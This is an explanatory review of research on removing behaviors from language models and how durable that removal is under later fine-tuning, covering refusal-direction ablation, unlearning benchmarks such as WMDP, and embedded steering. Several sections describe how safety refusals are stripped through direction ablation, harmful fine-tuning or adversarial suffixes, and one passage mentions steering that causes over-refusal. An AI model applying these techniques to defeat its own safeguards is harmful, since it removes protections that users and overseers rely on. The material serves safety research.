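# Durability of behavior removal in language models under later fine-tuning

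## How a behavior is removed from a language model

Behavior removal means stopping a language model from producing some kind of output, such as instructions for culturing a pathogen or a private fact. Developers can alter the signals inside the model while it runs, edit its stored numbers directly, train it to lose a body of knowledge, or train it to decline. Users usually change the model afterward, by training it further on their own data or compressing it to fit cheaper hardware. They sometimes also write prompts designed to bring the old behavior back. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the removal survives.

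### Weights, activations and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model generates text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in current models often has more than a thousand entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the rest of the text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next one. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the computation.

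A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the matrices that transform the model's vectors. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. A developer who releases an "open-weight" model publishes its weights. Activations are the vectors the model computes at a given layer and token. They depend on the prompt and disappear when the run ends.

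A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. If x is a token's activation at the start of a layer, the layer computes

x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

Attn, the attention part, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token by itself. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a view that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The layers use the stream as a shared channel. *Talking Heads* traces how early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. A signal that one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, and a later layer can add a cancelled signal again.

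### Fine-tuning: SFT, RLHF and LoRA

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in a large body of text. An optimizer adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on new data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, making each token of those answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it with a score instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the usual sequence, in which SFT comes first, a separate reward model is then trained on human preferences, and the language model is then adjusted to earn higher reward. People preferred the answers of a model fine-tuned this way to those of GPT-3, even though it had 1.3 billion weights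 and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Retraining every weight is expensive, so many users train a small addition. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the standard way to do this. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and the optimizer trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

y = Wx + BAx.

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 256 times fewer. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that users can merge BA into W after training, which adds no computation when the model runs. If a developer removed a behavior by editing W, those edits stay unchanged during LoRA training, but BA can still offset their effect on the output.

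### Finding a direction and projecting it out

Many concepts and behaviors correspond roughly to a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the model expresses the concept or behavior. Some features don't fit this pattern, and Braun judges it almost certainly false that all or nearly all features are linear in this way.

To estimate a direction, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, one that elicits the behavior and one that does not. They average the activations in each set, at a chosen layer and token, and subtract:

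v = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it).

Dividing v by its own length gives a unit vector d. For any activation h, the number dᵀh then measures how far h extends along d, and the projection formula takes that part away:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh).

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, two harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 5) and (3, 5), with mean (4, 5). Two harmless prompts produce (2, 1) and (0, 1), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4), and dividing v by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8).

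| Prompt | h | dᵀh | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| Harmful 2 | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Harmless 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| Harmless 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |

After the projection, harmful 1 and harmless 1 have the same activation, so later layers cannot use this vector to distinguish them. As collateral damage, the distance between the two harmful prompts shrinks from 2 to 1.6, because part of their difference lay along d. Real prompts do not form such exact pairs. If researchers apply the formula only at the layer and token where they measured d, it guarantees only that the two sets have the same average activation, not that individual prompts do.

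### The refusal direction

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get one candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction, then kept the vector that worked best on separate validation prompts. The models answered harmful requests they had refused before when this vector was projected out at every layer and token. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, which a model declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

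Developers want to keep refusal, so removing it is an attack on the model. Refusal became the standard test case for behavior removal partly because refusals are easy to count.

Removing the direction had a large but uneven effect. On HarmBench, a set of harmful test requests, the share that Qwen 7B answered rose from 7% to 79%. For Llama-2 7B, the share rose from 0% to only 23% with its default system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a user's message, but to 80% without it. The one-paragraph system prompt therefore preserved much of Llama-2 7B's refusal after the direction was removed.

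Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, but ablation left several refusal components behind. Arditi and colleagues called their original result an existence proof and left open what the direction means. Their formulas are still used. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applied the same difference of means and the same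 projection to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Five kinds of removal

Inference-time steering applies a formula such as the projection to the model's activations while the model runs. The weights don't change, so anyone who loads them without the steering software gets the original behavior back.

With embedded steering, the developer makes the equivalent change in the matrices whose outputs are added to the residual stream. Glass, Tucker and colleagues explain in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) that this is possible because the projection is linear. The removal is then part of the weights and requires no extra computation at run time.

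Deleting neurons and rewriting facts are more local edits, which change a small, known part of the weights. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP, and setting its weights to zero switches it off. A fact-editing method adjusts a few MLP matrices so that, for example, a prompt about a company's chief executive produces a different name.

Unlearning trains a model to lose what is covered in one set of text, the forget set, while keeping what is covered in another, the retain set. This changes the model's weights, though the changes may be confined to a few layers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called CUT, now known as RMU, that updates three layers.

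Safety fine-tuning uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a model to decline certain requests. It can change every weight slightly, so the learned refusal can't be traced to particular weights, even if its effect on activations is mostly limited to a single direction, as work on the "refusal direction" suggests. The training targets the model's answers, so it leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

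### Two tests: WMDP and MMLU

Researchers test whether refusal has been removed by counting refusals, and whether knowledge has been removed by giving the model an exam. The usual exam is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) from Li and colleagues, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Specialists wrote the questions, which were filtered to exclude sensitive material. The WMDP paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

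The questions are called a proxy because they cover precursors and neighbors of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. They checked the proxy against 122 biosecurity questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish, and accuracy was similar on the private and public sets both before and after unlearning.

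WMDP scores give little information about whether a model refuses questions. Li and colleagues count as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability, so a model that would decline the question in conversation still gets a score.

A removal that wrecked the whole model would also lower its WMDP score to 25%. Researchers therefore also test general knowledge with MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, so chance is again 25%. Researchers were still using the two tests together in November 2026, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

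Unlearning lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model had beaten chance on biosecurity by 40.5 points, and unlearning removed 36.2 of them, or 89%. On the cybersecurity questions it started at 42.9%, less than 18 points above chance, so it had less to lose. Although the MMLU average fell only slightly, accuracy fell steeply on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forgotten material. Projecting out the refusal direction lowered MMLU less, from 79.9% to 79.8% in Llama-3 70B.

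### What happens to a model afterwards

Fine-tuning, quantization and adversarial prompting can each later bring back a removed behavior. The first two are routine. Open-weight models are meant to be adapted, and users adapt them on a large scale. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Automated systems inflate such counts, but the adapted models themselves are public. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found large family trees of fine-tuned models.

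Quantization means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether it runs on a laptop. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including image and audio models. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of those downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA, reached 8.8%. A third party often does the quantizing, so users may run a version that the original developer never tested.

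Closed models are less exposed to later fine-tuning, but some providers fine-tune them on a customer's data without releasing the weights. Google Cloud offers this for several Gemini models, and Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* teaches the process using Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. It no longer accepts new users, but existing users can still start training jobs for the coming months.

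Adversarial prompting needs no access to the weights. The attacker changes only the input, which shapes the activations. Arditi and colleagues examined one small model, Qwen 1.8B, and one adversarial suffix, a string that stops the model from refusing a harmful request when added to the end of it. The suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length left the alignment high.

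## The difference between suppressing a behavior and removing it

Suppression stops a behavior from appearing in a model's output. Removal also leaves nothing in the weights that anyone could use to recover the behavior. A model with a suppressed behavior and a model with that behavior removed can give identical answers on every test question. The difference matters once somebody changes the weights or finds a prompt that gets past the suppression.

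Researchers often use "unlearning" to mean both suppressing a behavior and removing it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing the influence of particular training data from a model's parameters and keeping particular content out of its outputs. In their view, most unlearning methods for generative models work only on outputs and resemble alignment training more than forgetting. Their notion of removal concerns documents in the training set, though, whereas a developer worried about a dangerous fact cares about the fact, whichever document it came from.

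### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it means to remove a fact from a model. Their example compares two worlds that differ only in whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, as it actually was, or in 1949. In each world, a developer trains a model on that world's texts and then applies unlearning to the founding year. If the unlearning removes the year, the two models' weights should differ only because of randomness in training.

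Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method. The method fully removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, the uncertainty is one bit. If an examiner with full access to the edited weights could name the right year 90% of the time, the weights would still hold at least 0.53 of that bit. If the mutual information were zero, no examiner could do better than a coin flip. The criterion applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge, since anyone with a rough idea of what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago.

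Training a model to avoid the right answer does not meet this standard, because the avoidance can itself be a clue. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, unlearned some of them, and retrained comparison models without the unlearned people. On GPT-2 Small, the comparison models gave the true city an average log-probability of −9 nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Models unlearned with NPO, a method that trains the forgotten answers to be less likely, gave it −33 and −36. Much of that drop was general damage that also affected people no model had learned about, but the forgotten people's cities fell 8 to 10 nats further. Every unlearned model in the study pushed the forgotten answers down in this way.

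*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) requires less, only that nobody can recover the answer from the model's outputs or activations. Weights can hold information that activations don't reveal. Deeb and Roger note that probes, simple classifiers trained to read an answer from the activations, do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, yet adversarial prompts can still extract the knowledge.

### The older standard: retraining without the data

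Before this, researchers mostly compared an edited model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. Bogen and colleagues report that the field calls such retraining the "gold standard".

The two standards give the same result when a fact appears only in the forget set and the remaining data give no clue to it, because the retrained weights then cannot depend on that fact. They give different results when the remaining data do contain clues. In one of Bogen and colleagues' examples, a developer deletes a person's records and retrains, which fully meets the retraining standard. But the new model has learned from many similar people, so a user who supplies a few public details can still get it to infer that person's health status. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports a related limit, that retraining on top of a pretrained model leaves the pretrained representations in place.

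There is also no single retrained model to compare with. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, rebuilt their reference model several times and found that scores on individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore uses a population of retrained models as its reference.

A developer may not be able to reach even a good reference from the trained model alone. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that different datasets can produce the same model yet require different models after the same deletion. For example, a toy learner that stores only the largest number it has seen will store 9 after training on either {3, 9} or {7, 9}. If someone then deletes the 9 from the dataset, retraining would give 3 in the first case and 7 in the second, but a developer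 with only the stored 9 couldn't tell which result is correct.

A model can match the reference on the questions a tester asks and still keep the knowledge. Yang and Yeung tested unlearned models that looked adequate on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases, the models' loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than it would be for facts they had never learned.

Applying the mutual-information criterion directly to a large model is infeasible because it would require pretraining the model many times on altered data. In practice, testers try to bring the removed behavior back.

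### From recovery to presence

If the target returns after further training, testers usually conclude that it never left. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The later training data contain no information about the target.
2. A model without the target would not show it after the same training.
3. The edited model does show it after that training.
4. So the target was still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to satisfy these premises. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another. For instance, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain doesn't help in guessing the year Pac-Man came out. The developer applies unlearning to all the facts. The tester then trains the model on some of them, called T, and asks it about the rest, called V. Training on T may undo a general tendency to withhold such answers, but it shouldn't teach the model the answers in V.

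| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, sorted into ten categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates or skill questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning by the experimenters |

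Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B. For each dataset, they used four parts of 157 questions each as T and a fifth as V, and ran the test with two choices of V. They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. RMU disturbs the activations at some layers when the input concerns the forget set. The third method trains the model on sentences that state each wrong answer to a question as fact. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove the fact in every format.

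They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. On the three pretrained datasets, the rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when they applied RMU to the Years data so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, training on T still restored high accuracy on V.

For the birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same training, so its recovery rate would be at least 31%. A rate under 35% is therefore about what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse.

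This result was sensitive to a small error in the data. An early version of the dataset contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and the testers could recover the information with that version. A reviewer's question led them to find and replace the duplicates, which eliminated most of the recovery after gradient difference and wrong-answer training.

The difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts matters for benchmarks. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains questions about 200 invented authors. Experimenters fine-tune a model on these questions and then try to make it unlearn some of them. A method could do well on TOFU and fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is usually what developers want to remove. Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset, so it is unknown how much such benchmarks overstate a method's success.

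### Where the argument can fail

Fine-tuning a model on some facts may help it answer questions about others that look independent. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other people. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have been recalling the answers. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

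Prompts can also supply information. Feng and colleagues calculated that a 100-token adversarial prompt can encode about 1,500 bits. An earlier attack with a prompt of that length had raised accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to nearly 55%, and they estimated that this many correct answers would require about 1,430 bits. The prompt's capacity alone is weak evidence that it supplied the answers, since the attackers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions. To test directly whether a prompt can supply answers, Feng and colleagues overfitted a copy of Llama-3.2-1B to the test questions, optimized a prompt on that copy, and gave the prompt to the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

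To guard against both problems, the tester can give the same later training to a control model that never had the target, and count only the difference between the two models. Deeb and Roger had such a control for the birthdays, but for the pretrained datasets they relied on choosing independent facts. This makes the 88% figure somewhat less certain, though leakage would have to be very large to account for it.

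Kaleem used never-taught controls throughout, but only with invented facts and models of 124 million and 596 million weights. Kaleem also built models designed to hide facts, freezing the lower layers that encoded the facts and using NPO to change only the upper ones. These models' answers were almost indistinguishable from those of a never-taught model, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Kaleem then retrained the models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half. The gain in accuracy distinguished the hidden-fact models from the never-taught one more clearly, scoring 0.65 to 0.80 on the same scale.

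The same relearning test detected surviving facts after ordinary unlearning of the larger model. The score was 0.82 after RMU and 0.58 to 0.61 after NPO, even though probes could read the facts no better than in a never-taught model. NPO's margin is small, and Kaleem ran the relearning test against only one never-taught model. Still, these facts also came from fine-tuning, so the result gives less reason for optimism than the birthdays might.

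Deeb and Roger ran a similar check. They taught the birthdays to the lower half of Llama 3's layers and then made the model unlearn some of them by changing only the upper half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83%.

Whether an edited model shows the target also depends on the question format. With an adversarial prompt, Feng and colleagues' unlearned model picked the right letter for 53.9% of the biosecurity questions. When they graded the text it wrote instead of the letter it picked, only 26.3% of its answers were right, close to guessing. A model may recognize the right answer among four options but still be unable to produce it.

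A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering the facts in T would not uncover those in V. Recovery can also fail because the training settings were poorly chosen. After a wide search over settings, Deeb and Roger recovered as much from a model built to resist fine-tuning as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

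A test of unlearning can use too little data to reject any model. Yang and Yeung screened 820 unlearned models by ranking each model's scores on four forgotten facts against its scores on four facts it had never learned. With so few facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 70, which is too large to reject any model after correcting for the number tested, so all 820 passed. When the screen used 16 never-learned facts, it rejected 498. Of the 322 that still passed, only 28% matched the never-learned level to within the noise of retraining.

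### Skills and dispositions

The removal of a skill is harder to test than the removal of a fact, because practice on one problem usually helps with others. For this reason, Deeb and Roger say their method does not cover capabilities such as coding. If an edited model writes good Python again after training on a thousand programs, it may have relearned the language from those programs.

Speed of recovery might seem to settle such cases, since a skill that returns after a handful of examples was presumably still there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a measure of how much a model takes from its training data:

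EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before training on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the predictive information, in bits, that training moved from the data into the weights. Teaching a new ability requires more information than bringing out a latent one, which may take little data.

But Donoway and colleagues also show that one example can eliminate many bits of uncertainty about a rule. Suppose a developer removes a model's ability to write in a particular shift cipher, where every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. There are 25 possible shifts, so the key contains about 4.6 bits of information, which a single enciphered word supplies. A model that still had the general idea of a shift cipher could use the key again after one example, even if the edit had erased the key completely.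 Fast recovery is therefore good evidence that a behavior was still present only when the examples contain too little information to specify it.

A disposition such as refusing harmful requests may take even less data to restore. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and the share of malicious instructions it followed rose from 1.5% to 95.5%. Further training on one selected example of a refusal brought the share down to 0%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten safety examples reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, and that 50 reversed the damage from 5,000.

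The one example is a demonstration of refusing, so it may have taught the models to refuse rather than revived a dormant behavior. If a model can still recognize harmful requests, it only has to learn to decline them. Some of Zhang and colleagues' other numbers also look like teaching rather than restoration. Mistral 7B followed 23.6% of malicious instructions originally, 98.5% after the harmful fine-tuning and 16.4% after the one example, so it ended up refusing more than it had at the start. All the models had earlier safety training, and the experiment lacks a control in which a model without any is trained on the same example.

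*When Safety Routing Breaks* gives another argument that refusal survives benign fine-tuning. Forcing the answer to begin with an apology substantially reduced harmful compliance without changing the weights. The paper argues that benign fine-tuning leaves the safety-relevant representations intact but disrupts the step from recognizing a request's intent to refusing it. That may be right, but a model that has read many refusals in pretraining would also tend to continue an apology with a refusal. For dispositions, it is often more useful to ask how much training it takes to change the behavior than whether the behavior was still in the weights.

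### The retained effect

A measure of durability can leave the question of presence open and record only how much of the change in behavior lasts. The retained effect is the share of a removal's original effect that survives a later change:

retained effect = (original − after change) / (original − after removal).

The retained effect is the share of the original change in score that remains after later training, with all scores taken from the same test. Glass and colleagues call this ratio "preservation". A value of 1 means the whole effect survives, and 0 means none of it does. For example, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3%, a drop of 36.2 points. If later training raised the score to 47.4%, 18.1 points of that drop would remain, and the retained effect would be 0.5. The value exceeds 1 if later training pushes the behavior further in the direction of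 the removal, and falls below 0 if it pushes the behavior past its original level.

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate differs from the retained effect. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% before unlearning, 30% after it and 70% after retraining, while the original model's accuracy is 82% after the same retraining. The recovery rate is 70 / 82, or 85%, and the retained effect is (80 − 70) / (80 − 30), or 0.2. Converting a recovery rate into a retained effect requires the underlying accuracies.

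The retained effect depends on the test. A model can lose most of the effect on multiple-choice questions while keeping most of it in the text it writes. Glass and colleagues also warn against comparing values across different kinds of measure, such as refusal rate, which ranges from 0 to 1, and answer length, which has no practical ceiling. The retained effect is also unstable when the original removal was small. If an edit lowered a score by only four points, a two-point error in the later measurement shifts the retained effect by 0.5.

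Durability also depends on the amount of later training, so a single measurement applies only to the amount tested. An edit that looks durable after 100 steps may be gone after 10,000. Later training can also change the behavior for reasons unrelated to the edit, so Glass and colleagues gave some unedited models the same training for comparison.

Finally, Glass and colleagues found that edits lost more of their effect when the data and method used in later training opposed them more strongly. For example, an edit that stops a model from refusing could have a retained effect near 1 after training on cooking recipes, but a much lower one after training on data that include refusals.

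## Steering directions under later fine-tuning

A developer who has found the direction for a behavior can write it into the model's weights, apply it every time the model runs, or apply it only during fine-tuning and switch it off afterwards. Later training can counteract an edit to the weights. It can't change a vector stored outside the weights, but it can change the model so that the vector no longer has the same effect.

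### Writing a projection into the weights

Embedded steering starts from the projection h′ = h − d(dᵀh). The attention and MLP parts of a layer each end in a matrix W, which multiplies an internal vector z and adds the result to the residual stream. Substituting h = Wz gives

h′ = Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z.

The developer can therefore compute W′ = W − ddᵀW once and store it in place of W. The edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream, usually the token embedding and the attention and MLP output matrices. The stream is the sum of what these matrices add, so if none of them can write along d, the stream has no component along d at any layer.

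For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and an invented matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), then dᵀW = (3, 2), and W′ has rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). For z = (2, 1), W outputs (4, 7). Projecting out d turns this into (−0.8, 0.6), which W′ outputs directly.

With a factor a between 0 and 1, the edit W′ = W − a·ddᵀW removes only part of the component along d. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the behavior. The plus-sign edit only scales up the existing component along d, so it can't create a new behavior.

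Another common form of steering adds a fixed vector, h′ = h + d. No change to W can reproduce this, because a matrix always maps z = 0 to 0, while the added vector must be the same for every z. A separate bias term could hold this constant, but the output matrices in Llama models have none.

### Five edited models after ordinary training

In an August 2026 paper for the EMNLP conference, Glass and colleagues tested how long such edits last. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. They edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on ordinary data, and compared each model's behavior before the edit, after the edit, and after fine-tuning.

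One edit, refusal ablation, projects out the refusal direction. Ordinary training data contain some refusals, which work against this edit. The other edit, brevity amplification, strengthens a direction that separates responses to requests for a very brief summary from ordinary responses. Refusal ablation used the full projection at every layer in the three Llama models. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, it used a partial projection whose strength varied by layer. An automated search chose these strengths to limit changes on harmless prompts. Brevity amplification varied by layer in all five models because a uniform edit produced garbled text.

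For SFT, Glass and colleagues used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 examples. For RLHF, they used prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. Both kinds of training updated all the weights. The researchers then measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused, and the average length of its answers to 300 questions asking for a brief summary.

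| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B | SOLAR-10.7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before the edit | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Refusal rate after the edit | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Refusal rate after SFT | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Refusal rate after RLHF | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
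| Refusal edit, retained after SFT | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Refusal edit, retained after RLHF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Brevity edit, retained after SFT | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.73 |
| Brevity edit, retained after RLHF | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the retained effect of refusal ablation after SFT is

(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47,

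with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.57. Slightly more than half of the edit's effect was gone.

Across the five models, SFT undid 69% of the refusal edit and RLHF only 2%. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training opposed the edit. SFT on OpenOrca gives the model complete refusals to imitate. RLHF provides a sparser opposing signal because the model sees only prompts and learns from the scores of its own answers. RLHF also has few refusals to reinforce when the edited model almost never refuses.

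The comparison can't show that RLHF itself does less damage than SFT, because the two used different data, and SFT ran for 1,024 steps against about 420, with a learning rate ten times higher. Glass and colleagues decline to compare the methods formally. They also didn't vary the share of refusals in the SFT data, so it is unknown whether 26 refusals would have done less damage than 260, or whether 2,600 would have done more.

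Unedited models that went through the same SFT mostly kept their refusal rates, so the training didn't simply make every model refuse more. SOLAR is an exception, since the refusal rate of its unedited version rose from 0.60 to 0.79, while that of the edited version reached 0.62. The edited SOLAR therefore still refused 17 points less often than the unedited version after the same training, even though its retained effect of −0.04 suggests that nothing was left of the edit.

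RLHF also shortened the unedited models' answers, from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9. The edited models averaged 59.4 after RLHF, so most of their brevity came from the edit. The published controls don't cover brevity under SFT, so some of the values above 1 may reflect SFT's own effect on length.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. After SFT, brevity survived completely in the three Llama models and mostly or entirely disappeared in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR. Qwen3-14B's low value is partly an artifact, because its answers were so short to begin with that the loss amounts to about 10 tokens. Qwen3-14B and SOLAR also lost the most on refusal, where they had the partial edit and the Llama models had the full one. The difference probably lies in the models, though, because all five had the same kind of edit for brevity and these two still did worst.

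### The edit survives where the behavior does not

Refusal could have returned because fine-tuning undid the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices write along d, which is the length of the vector dᵀW. Their recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖),

where the subscripts stand for the fine-tuned, edited and original weights. A value of 0 means that the edit is intact and 1 that the matrices write along d as strongly as they originally did. Over 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.019. In the refusal runs with SFT, where most of the behavior came back, it averaged 0.010.

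Because ρ compares only lengths, a low value doesn't show how much of the edit the training update cancelled. The researchers therefore also calculated that share entry by entry. The largest value was 0.79%, in SOLAR's refusal run with SFT, and the average was 0.09%.

Fine-tuning still changed the weights along d, by 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. The vector dᵀW describes which inputs make a weight matrix W write along d, and fine-tuning produced a different vector from the one the edit had removed. In the six runs with the full projection, the mean cosine between the new vector and the original was 0.071, which means that about 0.5% of the new vector's squared length lay along the original.

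These figures were bound to be small, because fine-tuning changes weights very little. The change along d averaged 1.2% of the original weights' size in that direction. Even if all of it had gone toward undoing the edit, it could hardly have reversed more than a few percent. The measurements rule out simple reversal, but it is more informative that such a small update brought back most of the refusals.

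Finding an edit in the weights therefore doesn't confirm that it still works. Glass and colleagues suspect that the returning refusals take other pathways through the model. If so, projecting out the same direction a second time should have no effect, but they didn't run this simple experiment. They also measured only the attention and MLP output matrices, and they didn't test LoRA or quantization.

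### Vectors kept outside the weights

Glass and colleagues recommend steering at inference time when the developer controls the software that runs the model, since the developer can recompute the steering vector after each round of fine-tuning. The approach suits companies that serve a model themselves, because users of an open-weight model can leave the vector out.

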